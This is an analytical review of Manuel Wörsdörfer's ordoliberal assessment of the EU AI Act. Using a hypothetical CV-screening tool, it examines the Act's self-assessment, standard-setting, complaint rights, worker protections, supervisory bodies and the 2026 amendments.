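# Manuel Wörsdörfer's Ordoliberal Assessment of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

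## The paper, the draft law and the ordoliberal standard

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It bans a few uses, sets strict conditions for a larger number and leaves most systems alone. Manuel Wörsdörfer assessed the draft in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), while the EU's institutions were still negotiating it. He judged it by the standards of ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought which holds that the state should set and enforce the rules of a competitive market and prevent concentrations of private power. Wörsdörfer, who teaches management and computing ethics at the University of Maine, concluded that the law could realise central ordoliberal principles, but only if it were reformed. The paper names seven weaknesses in how the law would work and proposes a remedy for each.

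Wörsdörfer posted the manuscript in August 2023. In the same month the university announced, in *Dr. Manuel Wörsdörfer publishes AI ethics paper*, that the journal *AI and Ethics* had accepted it, and the journal published it in September. For this literature review, Wörsdörfer read the draft law, the changes that EU governments and the European Parliament wanted, and the commentary of lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups, and compared them with a list of ordoliberal principles. The paper contains no new evidence about how the law performs, and there could hardly be any in 2023, since no part of the law was yet in force. Most writing on the draft was legal or political, and according to Wörsdörfer nobody had yet examined it from an ordoliberal point of view.

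The paper's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It mentions only in a footnote four more general weaknesses of the draft law that Wörsdörfer had discussed elsewhere: a tendency to put business and innovation before human rights, a vague definition of an AI system, gaps in the risk categories, and inadequate treatment of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Wörsdörfer refers readers to a companion working paper, *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023), for the wider argument that ordoliberal ideas could help companies and governments make AI trustworthy.

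### Ordoliberalism

Vanberg's *The Freiburg School* traces the school to the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. Its founders were the economist Walter Eucken and two jurists, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth. Their faculty housed both law and economics, and this combination shaped their view of a market as a legal order that somebody has to build and maintain. Eucken took this view abroad in 1947, when he was the only scholar based in Germany at the founding meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an international circle of liberal thinkers. Kolev and Horn find strong parallels between his talk there and the work of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek.

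Wörsdörfer distinguishes the Freiburg group from a second branch, the "sociological neoliberalism" of Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow. ("Neoliberalism" was not yet associated with deregulation.) Röpke and Rüstow worried that markets use up the morality they depend on, so society has to replenish it outside the market. They saw the economy only as a means of serving people.

Both branches feared private power as well as state power. Under laissez-faire, private firms can come to dominate a market, and central planning concentrates power in the state, so the ordoliberals looked for a third way. They also worried that organised interests would exercise power through the state by obtaining favours from politicians. Their answer, as Wörsdörfer presents it, was a state strong enough to refuse such favours but confined to a limited task. It should stand above interest groups, treat everyone equally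 before the law, grant no privileges and act as a "market police". Strength here means independence and the ability to enforce rules, not a large public sector or an active industrial policy.

This leads to the school's best-known distinction, between regulatory policy and process policy. Regulatory policy (*Ordnungspolitik*) sets and enforces general rules for the market. An example is a law that forbids companies to fix prices with their rivals. It applies to every company, companies know it in advance, and it does not set prices itself. Process policy (*Prozesspolitik*) intervenes case by case in market outcomes, as when a government lends money to one failing airline. Ordoliberals favour regulatory policy and reject process policy. An inspector who applies a general rule to a single company is still carrying out regulatory policy, because enforcing the rules is part of the state's job.

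The objection to process policy is partly economic, since firms cannot plan around ad hoc decisions, but Wörsdörfer puts more weight on a political argument. Officials who decide case by case have discretion, which gives companies a reason to lobby them. The negotiations tend to happen in private, and the groups with the most to gain represent only a fraction of society. If they win, they gain privileges at everyone else's expense and more influence for the next round of lobbying.

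Ordoliberal ideas shaped West Germany's social market economy after the Second World War, and the Treaty on European Union still commits the Union to a "highly competitive social market economy". Ordoliberalism therefore has some relevance as a standard for assessing EU law.

### Eucken's principles and "ordoliberalism 2.0"

Eucken listed eight constituent principles, which describe what a competitive order needs to exist, and four regulating principles, which correct the failures of such an order. Wörsdörfer's standard is a revised list of ten principles for the digital economy, which the paper calls "ordoliberalism 2.0".

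| Principle | In Eucken's lists | In ordoliberalism 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive market order | Constituent | Yes |
| Price stability | Constituent | No |
| Open markets | Constituent | Yes |
| Private property | Constituent | No |
| Freedom of contract | Constituent | Yes, as one principle with liability |
| Liability | Constituent | Yes, as one principle with freedom of contract |
| Long-term orientation of economic policy | Constituent | No |
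| Interdependence of the constituent principles | Constituent | No |
| Correction of market power | Regulating | Yes |
| Income redistribution | Regulating | No |
| Correction of negative external effects | Regulating | Yes |
| Correction of abnormal supply reactions | Regulating | No |
| Limits on rent-seeking | No | Yes |
| Regulatory and competition policy | No | Yes |
| Rule of law | No | Yes |
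| Freedom from privileges and non-discrimination | No | Yes |
| Subsidiarity | No | Yes |

The criticisms of the Act use several of these terms. Markets are open when neither the state nor established firms can keep newcomers out. Liability means that whoever profits from an activity is also responsible for the damage it causes. Correcting market power means curbing firms that competition no longer restrains. A negative external effect is a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution, and correcting it means making whoever causes it pay. Rent-seeking means pursuing income through political favours instead of better products. Subsidiarity is the rule that a higher level of government should act only where a lower one cannot do the job well.

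The revision keeps six of Eucken's twelve principles. The most visible omission is price stability, which Eucken prioritized but which has little bearing on software regulation. The revision also drops redistribution and the correction of abnormal supply reactions, such as workers putting in longer hours because their wages have fallen.

The five additions are older than the label "2.0" suggests. Wörsdörfer finds subsidiarity in Eucken, Röpke and Rüstow, equality before the law in Böhm, and hostility to pressure groups in Eucken's principles of economic policy. By moving these ideas to the main list, he shifts the emphasis from managing an economy towards the conduct of the state and those who lobby it. This emphasis suits an assessment of who enforces a law and how independently.

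Wörsdörfer lists the ten in a footnote and a diagram and credits the list to a 2022 article on large technology companies and competition law, but does not defend the choice of these ten. Leaving something off the list does not mean rejecting it. Long-term orientation is missing, for example, but Wörsdörfer relies on it in the case against process policy.

### The Act and its three versions

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they could do. These levels come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021).

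The Act bans practices at the top risk level. The European Commission now counts nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The newest ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026.

Most of Wörsdörfer's criticisms concern the next class, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy. The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep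 technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before anyone may sell or use the system, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. National market surveillance authorities oversee it once it is on the market.

The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. The fourth, which includes spam filters and the vast majority of systems in use, carries no duties under the Act. Wörsdörfer merges these two levels and says transparency duties apply to all low-risk and minimal-risk systems, which overstates how much of the market the law affects.

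The Commission's proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different applications run. According to Wörsdörfer, the Council and the Parliament wanted to treat these models as high-risk. The final law gave them their own rules, which have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these rules.

Three versions of the text matter for judging the paper:

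- **The draft Act** is what Wörsdörfer assessed. It consists of the Commission's proposal of April 2021 together with the amendments of the two bodies that had to agree on it. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) dates the position of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to December 2022 and the Parliament's amendments to June 2023.
- **The Act** is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024.
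- **The amended Act** is the same law after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the amendment's most consequential change. The rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

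According to the amending regulation, the requirements were delayed mainly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Wörsdörfer had criticized both as weak, but his concern was their independence and resources, not their timing. More than three years after the paper appeared, the high-risk requirements bind no provider, so its predictions about weak enforcement remain untested where they matter most.

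### What Wörsdörfer credits to the draft

The Act's first strength is that it is binding law. Earlier efforts in AI ethics had mostly produced voluntary guidelines. The draft set fines of 10 to 30 million euros or 2 to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Parliament wanted to raise the maximum to 7 per cent. Ordoliberals define the state's task as making and enforcing rules, so by their standard everything else depends on the law being binding.

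Wörsdörfer also welcomes the law's reach beyond the EU and its possible "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt European rules because they want access to the European market. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still covers providers from any country if they place a system on the EU market or if someone uses the system's output in the Union. Wörsdörfer's paraphrase, that the law applies wherever a system affects EU citizens, is a little loose, because the law's reach depends on where the system is marketed or its output is used, regardless of citizenship.

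The draft's attention to data quality and discrimination is a third point in its favour. The European Commission proposed that data used to train and test high-risk systems should be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and that providers should examine the data for bias.

Wörsdörfer's praise for the institutions is more guarded. He thinks the division of tasks between the Commission and the member states reflects subsidiarity, and he counts the AI Board among the law's innovations. The Board, which he calls the EAIB, brings together representatives of the member states to coordinate and advise on the law. He values its potential but complains that it has no substantive powers and that the Commission, as its chair, has too much influence over it.

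Wörsdörfer overstates one of the draft's strengths. He credits it with "publicly accessible logs/database for AI systems" and regards them as an essential step in opening up systems whose workings outsiders cannot see. Only the database was to be public. Providers would register their Annex III systems in it, and anyone could consult the entries. The logs are automatic records of what a system does while it runs. Under the European Commission's proposal, the provider would keep them and show them to a national authority on reasoned request, and no article opened them to the public. Wörsdörfer's own summary of the draft, earlier in the paper, correctly mentions access only for authorities. The benefit is therefore considerably smaller than he suggests, because citizens could learn from the database that a system exists and what it is for, but not how it has behaved.

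Wörsdörfer also sees an ordoliberal spirit in the law's aims, but his evidence is thin. He quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi on a vision of AI that supports the economy, society and the environment, and adds the word "ordoliberal" to the quotation in square brackets.

The seven criticisms, in the paper's order, are these:

1. **Enforcement:** providers would carry out the conformity assessment of their own high-risk systems.
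2. **Democratic and judicial control:** private standards bodies would settle questions that belong with elected institutions and courts.
3. **Procedural rights:** people harmed by an AI system would have no right under the Act to complain or seek redress.
4. **Worker protection:** employees would have too little say over the AI that employers use to hire, monitor and rate them.
5. **Institutional clarity:** seven kinds of oversight body would share the work without a clear division of tasks.
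6. **Funding and staffing:** the authorities would have too few people and too little expertise.
7. **Sustainability:** the environmental costs of AI would appear only in voluntary codes of conduct.

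## Who checks high-risk systems, and who writes the standards

Wörsdörfer considers the draft Act's fundamental problem to be that providers assess their own high-risk systems, largely against standards that private bodies write. His first two criticisms are closely linked, because even an independent check is worth little if the standard is vague or lenient.

### A CV-screening tool on its way to the market

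Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and proposes a shortlist. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the company goes through six steps. The draft had much the same sequence.

1. The company decides whether its product is an AI system and whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists tools that filter job applications, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The scoring tool would not, because a listed system that profiles people (evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data) is always high-risk.
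2. It brings the tool into line with the legal requirements. It identifies the risks, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". It also tests the tool against metrics and thresholds of its own choosing, provided they are appropriate to the tool's purpose. The company has the most discretion here.
3. It chooses whether to follow harmonised standards. If it does, the law presumes that the tool meets whichever requirements those standards cover. If it does not, it has to find its own way of meeting them.
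4. It carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control" for this kind of tool, which means that the company checks its own work and no notified body takes part.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It then affixes the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in the EU database.
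6. It starts selling. Market surveillance authorities come in only now, and the legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, points out that they need sufficient reason to suspect a risk before they may evaluate a system. If the company later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Changes to a self-learning system that it planned and documented at the outset do not count.

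The tool can therefore start rejecting applicants without anyone outside the company having examined it. Wörsdörfer objects that providers decide whether their software is an AI system, whether it may cause harm and how to comply, so they could pass a system that breaks the rules.

Wörsdörfer wrongly calls the assessment "voluntary" when the law requires providers to carry it out themselves. He also mistakenly writes that the draft requires providers to follow harmonised standards, although his own footnote describes them as voluntary. The second error matters less in practice. Smuha expects most providers to follow the standards anyway, since the presumption of conformity leaves it to others to prove a breach.

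The law's classification rules have moved further from what Wörsdörfer wanted. Under the Commission's proposal, every system on the Annex III list was high-risk. The law now has an exemption that lets a provider decide that its listed system is not high-risk. Smuha traces the exemption to the Council's position of December 2022, and the Parliament kept the idea. A provider that uses it must document its reasons and give them to an authority on request, and the 2024 Act also required it to register the exempted system. But the provider still makes the decision, and an authority has to find the case before it can object.

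### The outside checks that the paper passes over

Wörsdörfer writes as if providers assessed all high-risk systems themselves. The draft Act required outside assessment in some cases, and the amended Act still does.

One exception covers biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can issue where standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise a notified body must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. (Smuha describes this outside assessment as compulsory for biometric identification, which is stricter than Article 43(1).) If the system is meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is close to what Wörsdörfer asks for,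 because a public regulator inspects the system before anyone uses it.

The other exception covers AI in regulated products. Such a system is high-risk only if product law requires a third party to assess the product, and that assessment then includes the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. According to Smuha, the Commission's proposal already used notified bodies for sensitive products, and neither the Parliament nor the Council tried to change that.

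The criticism therefore applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These areas still cover most of what worries Wörsdörfer, because they include the systems used to decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum.

Toy recalls offer some evidence that self-assessment produces worse results. Smuha cites a comparison by Larson and Jordan of the United States, which requires independent testing of toys, and the EU, which lets manufacturers certify their own. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for unsafe toys, so self-certification may not explain the whole difference. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to software, whose faults can be harder to recognise than a broken toy. A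 rejected applicant, for example, rarely knows how the tool scored everybody else.

There is also a reasonable case for self-assessment. Companies know their own systems better than outsiders do, which is the usual rationale for making them run their own controls under legal supervision. Outside audits cost money and take time, and a company that frequently updates its software might have to wait for an auditor at every substantial change.

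Auditors may also be scarce. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the arrangements for conformity assessment were not ready. Notified bodies that already work under product law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. If every provider of an Annex III system also needed an auditor, the wait would be longer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only delayed the rules. On that view, compulsory audits would add to demands that are already excessive.

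Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. This is a sensible test, but it requires evidence from providers who have assessed themselves under the Act, and they are not yet obliged to do so.

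### Who pays the inspector

Wörsdörfer also distrusts the outside inspectors, called notified bodies. They charge the providers they assess, so they have a financial reason to please them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an inspector serves the companies it should control. Article 43(1) strengthens the incentive by letting providers choose their notified body, so a strict one can lose business to a lenient one. Wörsdörfer adds that the market power of large technology companies increases the risk. He does not explain how, but one possibility is that an inspector would be especially reluctant to lose a customer with dozens of systems to certify.

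Smuha cites the French manufacturer PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many in Europe and worldwide. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants under a procedure, chosen by PIP, that required it to audit the company's quality management but not to inspect the implants. The case shows that a paid outsider can miss a gross violation, though the audit's narrow scope may explain the failure as well as the fee does. An auditor who read the CV tool's documentation but never ran the tool could make the same mistake.

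Wörsdörfer's main remedy is to require third-party audits for all high-risk systems. Its weakness is that it would bring far more business to the bodies whose independence he doubts. He sees the danger and insists that auditors be independent of the provider, but he does not say who should pay them.

The amended Act contains several safeguards:

- A notified body must be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors. It may not help to design or market high-risk systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
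- It must tell other notified bodies which approvals it has refused or withdrawn, so that a rejected provider cannot quietly try elsewhere.
- It must carry liability insurance unless the state bears the liability.
- National authorities can suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can do so if they fail to act.

These rules deal with the cruder conflicts of interest, but the provider still selects and pays the inspector. Breaking that link would take something like an authority that assigns auditors and pays them from a levy on all providers. Wörsdörfer comes close to this when he calls for "an independent regulatory agency" with powers to investigate and enforce. However, he treats the agency and the private auditors as one proposal, even though they differ in whether the inspector depends on the provider, which is the concern behind his capture argument.

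### Private standards and public values

The second criticism would apply even if every inspector were honest. A standard for a CV-screening tool has to settle non-technical questions, and fairness is the clearest example.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool shortlists 50 people, all of them qualified. If every qualified applicant has the same chance, the tool shortlists 30 men and 20 women. If it must shortlist men and women at the same rate, it picks 25 of each, but then a qualified woman has a 63 per cent chance and a qualified man only 42 per cent. Both rules can be defended as fair, but better engineering cannot satisfy both in this case. The Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which rule to use or how large a gap is tolerable.

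Wörsdörfer follows Laux and colleagues, who argue that the Commission and the Parliament should answer questions of this kind, because voters and courts can hold them to account. Instead, CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, answer them. Industry has the most influence there, while consumer and civil society groups lack the money, expertise and experience to take part on equal terms. Smuha adds that the experts there come mainly from engineering and computer science and rarely know human rights law. CENELEC's rules also call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", and Smuha doubts that fundamental rights can be measured that way.

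Wörsdörfer also objects to "techno-paternalism". The draft treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and experts and providers decide which risks are acceptable without asking the people exposed to them. This objection is too broad on its own, since passengers don't vote on brake standards either. It is stronger for the CV tool, because people disagree about what makes a shortlist unfair, whereas everyone agrees on what it means for a brake to fail.

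Later evidence largely supports the worry about industry influence. The AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 of the committee's members. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. The Observatory is critical of the process, and a headcount does not show how much influence each group has. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figures. When the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission answered in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them.

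The Observatory had also complained that the public could see neither minutes nor a list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission pointed out that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency. The dispute then went to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its role but found that important questions about transparency remained. On 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho asked the Commission to address them.

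Wörsdörfer is right that the Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard, but his claim about political and judicial control needs more qualification. The European Commission describes controls at several stages. It issues the request for standards, receives a progress report every six months and reviews the result before the standard gains legal effect. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft. After publication, the Parliament or a member state can formally object to the standard, and the Commission decides whether to keep it.

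The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on harmonised standards. In the *James Elliott* case of 2016, seven years before Wörsdörfer's paper, it treated them as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, which weakens Smuha's complaint that people would have to pay to read them.

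Public bodies have a say at the beginning and end of the process, but private organisations draft the standards in between. The Commission calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity" and says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard satisfies the law. This leaves a problem unsolved for the CV tool, because the choice of a fairness measure looks like technical content but is also a political decision.

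The standards are late as well. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to the Ombudsman's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and amended the request in 2025. They were still in development in February 2026. Laux and colleagues had predicted that interest groups would struggle to agree. The delay fits that prediction, though it could have more ordinary causes, such as the amount of work.

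Delays in setting standards affect providers unequally. Without standards, the maker of a CV-screening tool still assesses its own system, but with less guidance and more legal risk, whereas the maker of a biometric system must have its system assessed by a notified body unless common specifications exist. The Commission may issue such specifications if standards are late or neglect fundamental rights. Wörsdörfer does not discuss this option, although it would move some decisions from private committees to a public institution. The Parliament would still not vote on the specifications.

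### The tool under Wörsdörfer's reforms

Wörsdörfer wants outside audits, and he wants standard-setting to include consumers, workers and civil society. He also takes up a proposal by Laux and colleagues called "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require a minimum set of tests, documentation and public reporting. People closer to the situation, rather than the standard-setters, could then decide which trade-offs and thresholds are acceptable.

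Trade unions and anti-discrimination groups would then help to write the standard for the CV tool. The standard might require the company to report how often the tool shortlists men and women, and how often it fails to shortlist qualified applicants in each group. An independent auditor would check the tests and the documentation before the tool went on sale, and again after substantial changes. The figures would go to third parties such as employers, employee representatives or regulators, who would decide whether the tool was good enough for their purposes.

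Disclosure and auditing work better together. Without an audit, disclosure would depend on the company's honesty. An auditor can establish whether the company ran the tests and reported them truthfully, but has no special authority to say which shortlist is fair. Using both would also narrow the company's discretion in the second step, where it now chooses its own metrics and thresholds.

The proposal's effect depends largely on who the local decision-makers are. Wörsdörfer welcomes it as an application of subsidiarity, but for a CV tool the nearest decision-maker is usually the employer, who bought the tool to save time and may care little about the applicants it overlooks. If regulators or employee representatives decide instead, the same tool could be acceptable in one place and not in another. This would respect local judgement but somewhat weaken the common market rules that harmonised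 standards are supposed to provide.

Civil society groups have little money and experience, so a right to attend the standards bodies would not achieve much without funding and training. Under the amended Act, participants in standard-setting must seek balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, which is roughly what Wörsdörfer asked for. He got much less of what he wanted on audits, since neither the 2024 Act nor the 2026 amendment requires an outside check of the CV tool.

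## Complaints, workers, supervisors and environmental costs

An applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects can only seek a remedy afterwards, and Wörsdörfer's third criticism is that the draft Act gave her none. His remaining four criticisms concern employees, the supervisory bodies, their staff and the environment.

### The rejected applicant

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act gave people no right to complain to an authority or to take it to court if it ignored them, although EU data protection law gives them both. It also gave them no claim against the provider or the employer, and did not let campaign groups act on their behalf. Wörsdörfer invokes the ordoliberal principle of liability in support of such rights. He also argues that complaints could compensate for weak public enforcement, because affected people have a reason to pursue a breach even when the authority does not. He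 wants individual and collective complaints, affordable access to the courts, and a right for researchers, journalists and civil society groups to obtain information such as training data.

This criticism describes the Commission's proposal well, but it was partly out of date when the paper appeared. The Parliament's amendments of June 2023 already contained a right to complain, a right to sue an inactive authority, a right to an explanation and a provision for representative actions. Wörsdörfer cites the amendments elsewhere in the paper, but every work he cites for this criticism dates from 2021 or 2022.

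Most of the Parliament's additions survived. If a job applicant applies in 2028, when the high-risk rules bind CV tools, the employer must tell her that it uses one, under Article 26(11) of the text Osborne Clarke reproduces. Article 86 then lets her ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She might learn that a gap in her employment history lowered her score. But the employer does not have to tell her how the tool scored everybody else, which she would need to know to show discrimination.

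Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, so a trade union can complain without waiting for a victim to come forward. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on their case. Negotiators dropped the right to sue an inactive authority, so the complainant would have to look for such a right in national law.

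A public body that enforces equality law may be more useful to her. Article 77 lets it obtain the tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle the matter, it can ask that authority to organise a technical test, which could show how the tool treats men and women.

Representative actions will probably not help a job applicant. Article 110 adds the Act to an EU directive that lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups, but that directive protects consumers, and a job applicant is unlikely to count as one. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's scoring system has a better chance of qualifying.

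Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for CV tools do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant has few grounds for complaint unless the tool breaks one of the bans. She probably cannot demand an explanation either, because the provisions that make the tool high-risk do not yet apply.

Damages are a separate problem. The Act gives her no claim to compensation, and Wörsdörfer notes that two other laws were supposed to deal with civil liability:

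- **The AI Liability Directive**, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove a claim under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.
- **The revised Product Liability Directive** became law in 2024 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. However, it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and a lost job opportunity is none of these.

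The applicant can still sue the employer under anti-discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts are hard for an outsider to obtain. The EU has met the demand for a complaint procedure, at least in a weak form, but has moved away from the demand for liability. The Act does not give researchers and journalists the right to data.

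### Employees

The fourth criticism concerns existing employees. Employers use AI to distribute tasks, rate performance and prepare disciplinary measures. Wörsdörfer accepts that this can make work more efficient and safer, but he warns that constant monitoring, for instance through wearable devices, can invade privacy, cause stress and obstruct union activity. His ordoliberal argument draws on Eucken, who regarded unions as an essential counterweight to employers' power. Because AI gives employers more knowledge of their staff and more control over them, he argues, the law should strengthen the workers' side.

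Wörsdörfer would ban more workplace systems or classify them as high-risk. Employees and unions would take part in decisions to introduce AI, in human oversight and in standard-setting. Individual workers could object to particular tools and file complaints. He also suggests exploring whether member states should be free to give workers more protection than the Act does.

Article 2(11) adopts this last suggestion by allowing the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and to encourage collective agreements that go further. German works councils, for example, keep their right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees. The provision also settles a question Wörsdörfer raises under institutional clarity about whether states may add stricter workplace rules.

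The Act offers much less on participation. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Parliament had wanted employers to consult the representatives and seek an agreement. The final wording gives workers no right to object, so an employer can introduce a monitoring system that the entire workforce opposes, as long as it announces the system first and national law allows it.

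The list of bans has grown a little, and since February 2025 employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Workers and unions can also use the complaint procedure in Article 85.

How far early notice offsets employers' power depends on national law. A works council with a veto can use it in time if it learns of a system early. Where employees have no such power, notice alone doesn't improve their bargaining position. Leaving these powers to national law fits subsidiarity better than it addresses Eucken's concern about the power of employers.

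### How many supervisors?

In his fifth criticism, Wörsdörfer counts seven kinds of oversight body and finds the relationship between them vague. He thinks more than half a dozen institutions can hardly be justified, though he does not object to several levels of government sharing the work.

| Body in the paper's count | Role in the draft | In the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Checks systems on the market | At least one per member state |
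| National supervisory authority | Leads enforcement in its member state | Replaced by a market surveillance authority that acts as single point of contact |
| Notifying authority | Approves and monitors notified bodies | At least one per member state |
| Notified body | Carries out outside conformity assessments | Kept |
| Conformity assessment body | The general term for outside assessors, including notified bodies | Kept |
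| Post-market monitoring agency | No separate agency: providers monitor their own systems and authorities supervise them | The same |
| AI Board | Coordinates and advises | Kept, under a different chair |

The count is inflated. A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a state has approved, and post-market monitoring is the provider's task. Under the Commission's proposal, the national supervisory authority would normally also have served as the market surveillance and notifying authority. That leaves three or four distinct bodies, depending on the member state.

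The underlying complaint has nevertheless become more justified, because the final Act added an AI Office, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Existing financial supervisors also now oversee the AI that banks use in their financial services, data protection authorities or equally independent bodies oversee police systems, and product safety authorities oversee AI in products such as toys. The EU has about 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, though a figure that high presumably includes many offices that already policed ordinary products.

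If the CV tool's maker builds on another company's general-purpose model, a national authority supervises the maker. If the maker or a company in the same group developed the model, or if the tool is part of a very large online platform, the AI Office supervises the maker instead. The national authority still supervises an employer from outside the group, so the rejected applicant's case could involve two supervisors, one for the tool and one for the employer's use of it.

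### A stronger Board or a stronger Commission

Wörsdörfer wants decentralised regulation, in line with subsidiarity. He also wants an AI Board with more expertise, more resources and political independence, and he suggests giving it powers to investigate and regulate. These goals are in tension, since each power for a European board reduces what national authorities decide alone. They are compatible if the Board acts only where national authorities cannot do the job well, for instance against a company that sells the same system in all 27 member states, but Wörsdörfer does not propose this limit.

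Wörsdörfer also suggests that the Board might become a stakeholder forum, which is harder to reconcile with his other proposals. This would bring companies and campaign groups into the body that is supposed to investigate breaches, while ordoliberals want the enforcer to be independent of such groups. The final Act avoids the problem by giving stakeholders a separate advisory forum without enforcement powers.

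The present Board is more independent of the Commission than the one Wörsdörfer criticised. A representative of a member state now chairs it instead of the Commission, and its members adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, which the Commission can no longer veto. The AI Office attends without a vote, though it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board still advises, coordinates and issues opinions, and it cannot investigate or fine companies.

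Those powers went to the AI Office instead. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, the Office previously supervised general-purpose models and the systems that the same provider built on them. It now also supervises systems from other companies in the provider's group and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It still does not supervise AI in critical infrastructure, regulated products or the administration of justice, or certain systems used by police forces, border authorities and banks.

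Within its remit, the Office can demand information, inspect premises and order companies to explain their systems. It can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent for banned practices. A company that refuses to cooperate also risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The Office may close a case by making the company's commitments binding, which can be quicker than litigation. The Office must publish the main content of its decision, but the procedure still encourages the kind of private bargaining that ordoliberals distrust.

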